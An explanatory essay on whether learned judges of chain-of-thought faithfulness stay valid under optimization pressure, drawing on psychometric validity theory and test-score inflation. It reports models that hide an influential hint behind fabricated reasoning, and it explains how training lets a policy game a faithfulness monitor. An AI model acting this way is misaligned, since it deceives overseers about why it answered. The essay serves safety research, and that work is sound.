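# Can a Learned Judge of Reasoning Faithfulness Survive Being Optimized Against?

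## What is a faithfulness judge, and what does it mean to optimize against it?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. People read it to learn why a model answered as it did. This only works if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and often it does not. A faithfulness judge is a model that scores reasoning for faithfulness. Developers can also use the score in training, by rewarding a model for reasoning that scores well, but the model may then learn to raise the score without becoming more faithful.

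Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice chemistry question. A researcher then asks the same question again, adding only that a Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, believes the answer is D. The model now picks D. Its reasoning gives several steps of chemistry that favour D and never mentions the professor.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this kind of test, called a hint test, on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Besides the professor, the hints included a fake answer key in the question's metadata and a claim that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model's answer changed to the hinted option. For those cases alone, a second language model read the reasoning and decided whether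 it acknowledged the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, but in only 53.9% of those with the professor. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that other classifiers put the overall rate as high as 82.6%.

The test checks for one planted cause and doesn't examine the rest of the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Still, reasoning that omits the hint that changed the answer is at best incomplete.

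### Faithful, plausible, correct, monitorable

The chemistry in the example may be quite persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called this quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguished it from faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process. They concluded that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. For the same reason, people cannot supply the labels a judge might learn from. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that strict faithfulness would probably never occur in practice, and called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

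In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that the model's internal reasoning can't be observed, but collect human labels anyway. Two expert annotators checked more than 1,000 chains of thought for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and selective explanation. After they discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle, their agreement was between 81.0 and 97.2 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected scale on which 100 is perfect agreement. This shows that two people can read the signs consistently, but it does not answer Jacovi and Goldberg, because two people could agree just as well about plausibility. An annotator who saw only the second run of the chemistry question, with the hint cut out, might find nothing wrong with it.

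Faithfulness is easier to distinguish from correctness. Shen and colleagues counted 185 correct answers with unfaithful reasoning and 189 wrong answers with faithful reasoning, out of 1,183. Reasoning that accurately records a mistake is still faithful. In the hint test, correctness hardly matters, because a model that switches to D because of the professor and hides this is unfaithful even if D is right.

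Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes faithfulness tests as a proxy for it. But faithfulness relates the text to the computation behind it, while monitorability depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) argues that evidence for one does not establish the other. In one of its studies, three language models voted on whether another model's analysis of a piece of code was correct, partially correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, but matched human labels only 42% of the time, while always voting "correct" would have scored 53%. Unfaithful reasoning could not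 explain that failure, because the voters had everything they needed to check the analysis.

Faithfulness and monitorability can also change separately in training. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in fewer words. The models' faithfulness score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, while a monitor's ability to spot outside influences on the answer mostly held up.

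### What goes into a score

Researchers have built many faithfulness scores, and they differ most in what they take as input. In the table, "policy" means the model being trained, which gives each possible output a probability.

| Input to the score | Source of the number | Learned judge in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The written text alone | A model's rating of the text | Yes |
| Another model's prediction or continuation | Agreement between that model's answer and the policy's | No, the rule for scoring is fixed |
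| The effect of an intervention | The change in the policy's answer | No, unless a model interprets the result |
| Internal activations | A small classifier trained on them | Yes |

A learned judge in the strict sense is one whose own verdict is the score. The most common kind is a large language model with a written rubric. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used OpenAI's o3 this way to track faithfulness during training, without rewarding it. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) used a judge's score as a reward. That judge checks whether the reasoning follows the model's stated plan, fits its citations, supports the answer and rests on the documents cited. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests judges on similar criteria, namely whether each step follows and whether any is missing. All of these are properties of the text, so the invented chemistry could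 pass such checks if it were coherent enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) states that a scorer that has only the generated text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards.

Other scores depend on what a second model can do with the reasoning. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, prompt a "simulator" to predict how the policy would answer a changed question. In the chemistry case, the simulator would receive the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer D, and would have to predict the answer without the hint. If the reasoning justifies D by chemistry alone, the simulator would predict D again. The policy answered B without the hint, so the reasoning would score 0. If the policy instead writes that it followed the professor, the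 simulator has a reason to expect a different answer. The score comes from comparing the simulator's prediction with the policy's answer, and the simulator is not trained to rate faithfulness.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a graded version of this idea. If a predictor is right in a share *a* of cases without the reasoning and *b* with it, the score is (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides. A rise from 60% to 70% therefore scores 0.25. The score also falls when the policy's answers become erratic, because no explanation can predict random answers, and this is a weakness when the score is used for training. On a diabetes task, one model's score dropped from 76.7% to 11.8% when its answers stopped reliably following the main risk factor, even though its reasoning still named the same one.

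*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead has other models finish the reasoning. The method cuts the policy's reasoning off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, passes each piece to three "listener" models, and rewards the policy for each listener that reaches the policy's own answer. This favours reasoning that others can follow. But a persuasive fabrication can also be easy to follow, so in the chemistry case the listeners might well answer D.

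Intervention measures change the reasoning or the model and record what happens to the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several. One cuts the reasoning short, another inserts a mistake, and a third replaces the text with meaningless filler. If the probability of the original answer drops, the model was relying on what it wrote. Paraphrasing is interpreted the opposite way, because a change of wording should not change the answer. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) edits the model so that it loses the content of one step, then checks whether the answer changes. None of these measures needs a learned judge, but they take a lot of compute, so Sun and colleagues ran them before training and not during it. A learned judge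 is attractive largely because it takes little enough compute to run on every output.

The last kind of score uses a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained a probe to detect reasoning that continues after the answer is settled, then froze it. To label the training data, they stopped a model after each step, forced it to answer, and noted the first step at which it answered correctly. They labeled every later step "theater". They acknowledge that this is a narrow sense of faithfulness. A short, invalid argument can pass, and a valid proof can fail if it includes a long restatement.

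During training, the probe takes its activations from a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text that the policy wrote. The policy can therefore affect the score only through its text, so for the purposes of optimization the probe is a text-only judge that uses a model's activations to score the text. Li and colleagues give a reason for caution about this kind of probe. They ran a model over its own earlier reasoning and trained probes on the activations, and ordinary text classifiers did about as well.

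Researchers can also give a learned judge better evidence. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) reruns the question without the information that the policy was told not to use, and tells the scorer whether the answer changed. This gives the scorer a chance of catching the chemistry example.

### How a score becomes pressure

Researchers already train models on such scores. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) lists methods that put a simulator, a judge, a trained classifier or a monitor in the training loop. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to optimize models for self-consistency, also proposes using faithfulness measures as training objectives.

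The scorer in these set-ups acts as a reward model, a learned function that takes a question and a response and returns a number. Developers usually build one from a language model, either by training it to give the better of two responses a higher number or by prompting it to write a verdict. A faithfulness judge becomes a reward model when developers use its score to help decide which outputs a policy should produce.

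The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to the same question, and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Ferreira and colleagues used values of N up to 16. The policy does not change, but users see only the selected responses, and selection is stronger when N is larger.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does change the policy. Ferreira and colleagues sampled 10 responses per question, ranked them by score, and kept the top and bottom ones as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Sun and colleagues built their pairs in the same way from intervention measures. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the original model as the point of comparison. For a chosen response *y⁺* and a rejected one *y⁻*, it increases

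β [ log( π(*y⁺*) / π₀(*y⁺*) ) − log( π(*y⁻*) / π₀(*y⁻*) ) ],

where π is the policy's probability for a response to the question, π₀ is the original model's, and β sets how strongly departures from the original count. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains, this needs no reinforcement learning. In the basic form the scorer does its work once, on outputs from the original model, and the policy never gets to try new tricks on it.

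Reinforcement learning gives the policy that chance. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of responses to each question and the scorer rates them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get values of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and the updated policy writes a fresh group. Over many rounds, its responses can drift far from the text used to check the judge. Pan and colleagues point out that the scorer must then extrapolate to outputs unlike those it learned from.

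All of these procedures optimize the judge's score, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. If a judge scores the tidy chemistry higher than an admission about the professor, training will produce more tidy chemistry.

### What it means for a judge to survive

A judge survives if, among the outputs of the policy trained against it, the ones with higher scores are still the more faithful ones. This criterion concerns whether the score is still a valid measure of faithfulness, which is easy to confuse with whether training made the policy more faithful.

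Training can make a policy more faithful even as the judge stops working. Suppose that before training, 60 of a policy's 100 responses are faithful, and the judge catches 32 of the 40 unfaithful ones. After training, 85 are faithful, but the judge passes all 100, so it doesn't help find the 15 that are unfaithful. If training is instead so light that the policy barely changes, the judge still catches 32 of 40 unfaithful responses, but the policy is no more faithful than before.

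Which answer matters more depends on what the judge is for. A developer who wants a more faithful model can discard the judge after training, provided other evidence confirms the improvement, but one who plans to keep using it as a monitor needs it to stay accurate. Parekh and Goyal checked both. They reported less theater after training, and they made fresh labels by forcing early answers again, to test whether the frozen probe could still separate the two kinds of reasoning. On their programming task, the probe separated them perfectly, though only for the narrow property it had learned to detect.

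They could get fresh labels because they had defined faithfulness by a procedure they could repeat. No such procedure exists for faithfulness in the full sense, so any test of whether the judge survives optimization has to compare it with another imperfect measure, preferably one that played no part in training.

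## What would it mean for a faithfulness score to stay valid?

Psychologists have long measured qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence, using tests they can check only against other imperfect tests. Their theory of test validity therefore suits a faithfulness judge well, and it lets us say more exactly what it means for a judge to survive training.

### A quality without a yardstick

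An employer who uses a test to predict job performance can check the test by measuring performance a year later and calculating how strongly the two correlate. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with tests that have no trusted measure to check them against. They called the quality that such a test is meant to measure a "construct". Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct.

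They proposed to define a construct by its connections to other things, some of them observable. In an invented example, a psychologist thinks that a new test measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, and .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking. They barely correlate with social class or career goals, so the test probably does not measure academic ambition. No single result is conclusive, but together the results fit anxiety better than academic ambition.

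Faithfulness has connections of this kind too. If reasoning is faithful, removing a step that the answer depends on should change the answer, and a reader should be able to predict how the policy would answer a related question. Evidence for a judge accumulates as its scores are found to correlate with several such results. But researchers first have to agree on the connections. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and a second who includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces only the second. Similarly, the probe that Parekh and Goyal trained to detect reasoning written after the answer is settled would not satisfy someone who wants reasoning to admit a hint's influence.

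A test can also become better than the standard it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch and fitted other regularities, such as stable melting points, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A judge that starts from doubtful human labels could become better than those labels in the same way, but only by fitting other observations better than they do, since agreement with the labels can't show an improvement on them.

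Cronbach and Meehl also considered experiments that deliberately change a score, such as coaching pupils for a test. Following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, they reasoned that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test is responding to real intellectual improvement. The test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if only the score improves. Training a policy on a judge's score is a form of coaching, and a held-out measure of faithfulness takes the place of the schoolwork.

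### Which kinds of agreement count

Two measures can agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different traits. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the score. It proposes measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method (discriminant evidence).

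Real tests often failed this comparison. In one data set from 1934, pupils rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the classmates also took a word-association test for the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, while the rating and the test score for the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16. A pupil's reputation seems to have influenced every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have seen consistent numbers and missed the problem.

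Plausibility is the obvious second trait to measure alongside faithfulness. A researcher could have a language model rate the same reasoning for both traits, and also run a hint test. If the model's two ratings correlate at .75 with each other, but its faithfulness rating correlates at only .15 with the hint test, the judge mostly measures how good the reasoning looks. Agreement from a second language model with a similar rubric would not show that the judge measures faithfulness, because both models use the same method. Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between similar methods as reliability, and reserved validity for agreement between very different ones. By that standard, the high agreement between the two annotators in *FaithCoT-Bench* is evidence of reliability.

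Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of the variation in a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least .40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then creativity accounts for between about 36% and 84% of the variation. The lower figure is tentative, because the two tests could share something irrelevant. The same arithmetic would apply to a judge that tracks plausibility, but only if plausible reasoning were no more faithful than other reasoning. In an untrained policy, plausibility and faithfulness may well be correlated, since clumsy fabrications look implausible. Training can remove that correlation,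 so limits calculated before training may not hold afterwards.

### What the score leaves out and what it lets in

A score can miss part of the construct it is meant to measure, and it can pick up things outside it. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called these problems construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and argued that every assessment suffers from both. Construct-irrelevant variance can make a test too hard, as when a science test requires advanced reading skills. It can also make a test too easy for some people, as when a question's wording gives away the answer or a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test.

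Judges given only the text are exposed to both problems. They underrepresent faithfulness because they have no evidence of what produced the answer. Their scores are also likely to include irrelevant variation, because fluency, length and a confident tone can all affect a rating. Before training, these errors may be small and partly cancel out over many outputs. Training against the judge can enlarge them, because the policy gets no reward for the aspects of faithfulness that the judge ignores, and a better tone earns as much as an honest admission if the judge scores them equally.

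Scores that do not rely on a verdict also vary for irrelevant reasons. In the early 1950s, many studies measured empathy by how well someone could predict another person's answers to a questionnaire after briefly watching that person. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis showing that such scores depend on how the predictor sees people in general, so a predictor could score well without reading the particular person's cues. The simulator that Hase and Potts use may have the same weakness, since some of its correct predictions could come from general patterns in how language models answer alone.

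Messick also held that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and not to the test. That meaning depends on who is responding and in what setting, so people have to check whether it carries over to a new group. A policy after training is in effect a new respondent, so even careful validation of a judge on the old policy's reasoning is at best indirect evidence that its scores are valid for the new one.

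Bad consequences of using a score count against its validity only when one of these flaws causes them. If training on a faithfulness score lowers a policy's accuracy because the policy can no longer rely on lucky guesses, the developer faces a trade-off, but the score may be working. If training fills the reasoning with empty phrases that the judge scores highly, the measurement is at fault.

### Why a good monitor may be a bad reward

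Kane (2013) argues that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not validate a use built on that interpretation, so each use needs its own argument. A mathematics test might be good enough for placing pupils in the right course and still be a poor basis for evaluating their teachers. Kane recommends writing out the argument as a chain from the test responses to the final decision, stating every assumption, and then checking each one.

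A developer who wants to monitor a policy with a faithfulness judge has to show that the judge separates faithful from unfaithful reasoning in that policy's outputs, on the questions users actually ask, with tolerable error rates. A test on a labelled sample can support all of this. Rewarding the policy for the score adds the assumption that the easiest ways for the policy to raise the score are ways of becoming more faithful. The labelled sample contains almost no evidence about this because its outputs were produced before the policy was rewarded for the score. It may not contain a single example of the tricks that training would find.

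Good performance as a monitor therefore does not justify using a judge as a reward. However, Kane notes that rejecting a use does not necessarily refute the interpretation behind it. A judge that breaks down under training could have been measuring faithfulness well until then, and it could still be useful on policies that nobody trained against it.

Researchers disagree about whether "validity" should cover both what a score means and how people use it. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that supporting a score's meaning and supporting its use are incompatible concerns, and that using one term for both has held the field back. Shepard (2016) argues instead that research should evaluate validity for particular uses, because people always design a test for some purpose. The choice of term matters little for a faithfulness judge, since on either view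 using its score as a reward needs its own defence.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject more of this tradition. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They consider correlations with other attributes irrelevant to validity and argue that researchers should instead study how the attribute affects the scores.

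The difference matters because a judge's scores can correlate with faithfulness without being affected by it. If a policy rationalizes more often on questions about politics than on arithmetic, a judge that gave lower marks to political answers would look fairly accurate on a mixed sample, although changing the faithfulness of an answer would never change its mark. Borsboom and colleagues would call that judge invalid from the start. A better judge might respond to gaps in the argument, which a policy often leaves when it works backwards from an answer. Unfaithfulness then does cause low scores, because it produces the gaps. If training teaches the policy to fill the gaps with invented steps, unfaithfulness no longer causes low scores, and the correlation disappears.

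This account clarifies what to look for, but it requires faithfulness to be a single attribute. It may not be one, since different measures of faithfulness give conflicting results. The definition is also lenient, because a score counts as valid as long as the attribute still affects it, even if training has made the effect much weaker. Someone who interprets the score as they did before training will then be badly misled.

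### Survival as measurement invariance

What the reader needs is a score that keeps its meaning when the policy changes. Psychologists have a precise condition for this, which they developed to compare test scores between groups such as men and women. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits it to Mellenbergh, who later co-wrote the causal account. Let *x* be a person's score, *w* the person's true level of the quality, and *v* the group. The score is measurement invariant if

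F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*),

where F is the probability distribution of the score. For a faithfulness judge, the groups are policies, and the condition becomes

P(score | faithfulness, policy) = P(score | faithfulness).

For a given level of faithfulness, a piece of reasoning's score should not depend on which policy wrote it. Psychologists can also apply this condition over time. *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) includes people who received different interventions, and the same people at different times, among the possible groups to compare. The groups may differ in their true levels of what is being measured, so training can make a policy more faithful without violating the condition, as long as equally faithful reasoning gets the same scores as before.

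Suppose that half of a policy's reasoning traces are faithful, and that a judge passes 90% of the faithful ones and 20% of the unfaithful ones, or 55% overall. After training, the share of faithful traces is still half, but the unfaithful ones have become more convincing. The judge now passes 70% of them, which raises the overall pass rate to 80%.

A reader who assumes invariance will take this for progress. If *a* is the pass rate for faithful traces, *b* the pass rate for unfaithful ones and *p* the overall pass rate, the share of faithful traces is

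*f* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With the old values for *a* and *b*, the reader gets (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 86%.

| | Before training | After training | What the reader infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that are faithful | 50% | 50% | 86% |
| Faithful traces that pass | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Unfaithful traces that pass | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| All traces that pass | 55% | 80% | 80% |
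| Passing traces that are faithful | 82% | 56% | 96% |

The pass rate does not distinguish the last two columns, or even rule out that the policy has become less faithful. If the judge now passed 78% of unfaithful traces, an overall pass rate of 80% would mean that only 17% of traces were faithful.

In the example, 56% of the traces that pass after training are faithful, compared with 25% of those that fail. The judge therefore still meets the minimum requirement for survival, that higher-scoring outputs be more faithful. But it now catches 30% of unfaithful traces, down from 80%, so it lacks the invariance that survival in the full sense requires. Invariance preserves whatever validity a judge had at the start, but it isn't enough to make the judge good, since one that passes half of all traces at random also treats every policy alike.

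Wu and colleagues explain failures of invariance with a regression line that relates the score to the true level. For one group, the line can start higher or be flatter, or the scores can scatter more widely around it. In the example, the line starts higher and is flatter, because a trace's chance of passing goes from 0.2 + 0.7*F* to 0.7 + 0.2*F*, where *F* is 1 for a faithful trace and 0 for an unfaithful one. A policy could also learn to write in a way that raises every trace's score equally. The slope would then stay the same, and a researcher who checked only whether scores still correlate with faithfulness would miss the change. Psychologists have often overlooked this kind of shift. In a review of applied studies cited by Wu and colleagues, 99% tested whether the slope was equal between groups, but only 12% tested whether the starting point was.

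Meredith also warns that a test that is invariant between men and women may no longer be invariant once a researcher divides each sex by age. Likewise, a judge could treat the old and new policies alike on average across a set of questions while becoming too generous on one type of hint and too strict on another.

Best-of-N sampling changes the relation between score and true level because it selects outputs by the score itself. Selecting one group would leave that relation intact if the score were invariant between groups, as Meredith proves. Suppose the judge from the example keeps its original error rates, the untrained policy writes four independent traces for each question, and users see one that passes if any does. At least one trace passes for about 96% of questions, so about 96% of the traces that users see have passed. The share of faithful traces rises from 50% to about 79%. But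 83% of the remaining unfaithful traces have passed, because the selection removed most of those that the judge could recognize. The formula for *f* now gives an impossible 108%. The policy has not changed, and the judge is no more likely to misjudge any given trace than before, but its score can no longer serve as a check on the outputs it selected.

### What pressure did to human tests

People were optimizing for test scores and statistics long before they trained language models. Campbell (1976) argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was achievement tests, which may be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence. When the scores become the goal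 of teaching, the tests lose that value and the teaching gets worse.

Both parts of the law could apply to a faithfulness judge. The score may stop tracking faithfulness, and the reasoning may become less informative than it would have been if nobody had rewarded it. Campbell thought psychologists had an advantage because they were used to working critically with measures they knew to be partly biased, and he did not conclude that people should give up flawed measures.

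Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) ran the best-known test of the idea in schools, reported in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They studied third graders in a large, poor urban district with high-stakes tests. The district had replaced its standardized test a few years earlier. Average mathematics scores dropped by roughly half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the following years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower on it than earlier pupils had when the district still used it.

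If scores had climbed because pupils were better at mathematics, the pupils should have done better on the old test too. Instead, they scored higher on whichever test their schools were preparing them for. The same level of achievement produced different scores depending on what the pupils had practised, so the district's test was not invariant over time. The district's own results would not have revealed the gap, which appeared only because the old test served as a held-out measure.

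One of the researchers, Lorrie Shepard, later described how narrow tests affect teaching in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. Early studies had found that when schools tested only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more demanding ones. This is an example of construct underrepresentation. Concentrating on the tested part of the subject was enough to open the gap, even if teachers did not cheat or teach tricks.

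Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores thin. Phelps also points out that this study did not name the district or the tests, so outsiders cannot easily check it or judge how typical the district was. This objection limits how far the size of the effect generalizes, but it is not another explanation for why scores rose on one mathematics test and the gains failed to carry over to another.

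Comparisons across states cover more pupils but are harder to interpret. Robert Linn and two colleagues reported in 1990 that scores on state and district tests seemed to be rising faster than scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that schools have little reason to prepare for. ASCD's *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Student Motivation and Learning* (2003) concluded from four independent measures of achievement that high-stakes policies had not increased learning. Chester Finn, a former assistant secretary of education, objected in Education Week (2003) that work on this question by the education researcher David Berliner had not adequately controlled for the many other policy changes that states were making at the time, and doubted that anyone could. Without such controls, a gap between two tests shows that the gains did not carry over, but flat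 scores on the independent test do not show that the policy had no benefit, because learning might otherwise have fallen.

Personality tests are in some ways a closer parallel, because they rely on what people report about themselves. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which people took the same test under different instructions, either to tell the truth or to "make yourself look good to an employer". If scores vary widely with the instructions, that limits how far a score can reflect a person's typical behaviour.

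Psychologists disagree about how much faking harms the tests when real applicants take them. Defenders argue that the scores can still predict job performance, even if applicants exaggerate. Critics answer that a correlation across all applicants can hide serious errors among the top scorers, from whom employers choose. Both can be right, depending on who fakes. If every applicant adds ten points, the ranking stays the same, although a pass mark based on honest volunteers' scores becomes too low. If only some add ten points, they move ahead of equally suitable people who answered honestly.

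The same distinction matters for rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so an equal lift to every response doesn't affect what the policy learns, though it would still distort any pass rate a developer reported. A lift that mainly helps unfaithful responses, as in the worked example, also changes the ranking, so training would favour such responses.

Reinforcement learning differs from human testing in several ways. Pupils are not rewarded after each sentence they write, and teachers respond to last year's results with many aims besides raising scores. Reinforcement learning can score a policy's outputs thousands of times and adjust the policy directly towards whatever scored well. Score inflation that took a school district years could, in principle, happen within a single training run. A policy also doesn't need anything like an applicant's wish to make a good impression, because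 training makes high-scoring text more likely whether or not the policy represents the text as misleading.

In other respects the developer is better off than the school district. Nobody can return a pupil to how they were before test preparation, but a developer can keep a copy of the original policy, ask both versions the same questions, and rerun either one with and without a hint. The developer can also train a second copy without the faithfulness reward, providing the control that Finn found missing from the comparisons between states. But the developer lacks a second test as good as the one Koretz and colleagues had. A different mathematics test still tests mathematics, and people broadly agree on what it should contain. The alternatives to a faithfulness judge each capture only part of faithfulness, and they often disagree even before training begins.

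## How well do faithfulness judges work before anyone trains on them?

Whether a judge survives training matters little if it cannot recognize faithful reasoning beforehand. A simple argument suggests that a judge given only the written text can never fully recognize it.

Suppose two models write the same texts with the same probabilities on every question a developer scores, but the first reaches its answers through the steps it writes, while the second settles on an answer before writing them. Let J(*t*) be the judge's score for a text *t*, and π(*t*) the probability that a model writes it. The model's average reward is the sum of π(*t*) J(*t*) over all possible texts. Both models have the same π, so they earn the same reward, and training on it cannot favour the faithful one.

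Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, construct something close to such a pair. In one example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first copy, and one that calls her a lawyer is faithful only to the second. A judge that sees only the question, the answer and the two explanations has to prefer the same explanation for both copies, so it can be right about only one of them and its accuracy over both cannot exceed 50%.

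The argument requires the two models to write exactly the same text, and real models rarely do. Left to itself, the first copy would probably write about research and the second about law. The argument also applies only to what the judge receives, and two models that write the same text once may behave differently when someone removes a hint or alters a step. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* makes the same point that the transcript alone can't show whether an answer needed its reasoning, and that finding out requires changing the reasoning and watching the answer.

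### Do unfaithful models give themselves away?

Unfaithful reasoning often looks different from faithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues sorted the unfaithful traces in FaithCoT-Bench into rationalizations of an answer the model had already settled on (about 42%) and chains of steps that do not really connect (about 58%). The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24%. But the annotators could label only what they could see, so these figures don't measure how much unfaithful reasoning shows no sign.

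In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) instead got labels from an experiment. They gave a model mathematics problems it had previously answered wrongly, this time with a hint towards the right answer. They kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with traces from problems it had solved unaided. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B answered E without the hint, but with the hint it wrote a coherent derivation of B that looks like genuine reasoning.

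The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier trained on the text reached 0.611 for Llama and 0.751 for a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, so the text carried some information about faithfulness. However, a probe given only the model's activations on the question reached 0.646 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen. Some apparent signs of unfaithfulness may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem.

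### Does a hard task force the reasoning to be honest?

A second reply is that reasoning can be monitored on tasks that a model cannot do without writing. Korbak and colleagues explain that a language model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next word, so a longer calculation has to pass through the written reasoning, which serves as working memory. In a 2025 paper, Emmons and colleagues argued that the known failures of monitoring came from tasks where the model did not need to write anything, and that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model does need it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites that paper and one other for the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when performance depends on it.

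Jia and Mu (2026) tested part of this claim in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The type of error differed between these sets, but difficulty mattered even when the type was the same. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in school mathematics. In a model that had learned to reason from one trained with reinforcement learning, errors led to wrong answers less often overall and difficulty made less difference.

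So the text constrains the answer more on harder tasks, at least in ordinary models. This shows that the answer depends on the text but, as Jia and Mu acknowledge, not that the text reflects the computation that produced it. A model could need its written steps and still leave out something that shaped them.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They had Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from a patient's record, and looked at cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. They then removed one fact at a time from the record and sampled the reasoning again, up to 2,000 times. If a model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, then at least (50 − 40)/50 = 20% of its correct answers depend at least partly on that fact, assuming the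 fact does not make other ways of reaching the answer more common.

By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. In its reasoning, the model almost never used either to justify its answer. When the researchers restored the fact just as the model had settled on its answer, and left the earlier reasoning unchanged, they saw only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence had passed through the reasoning.

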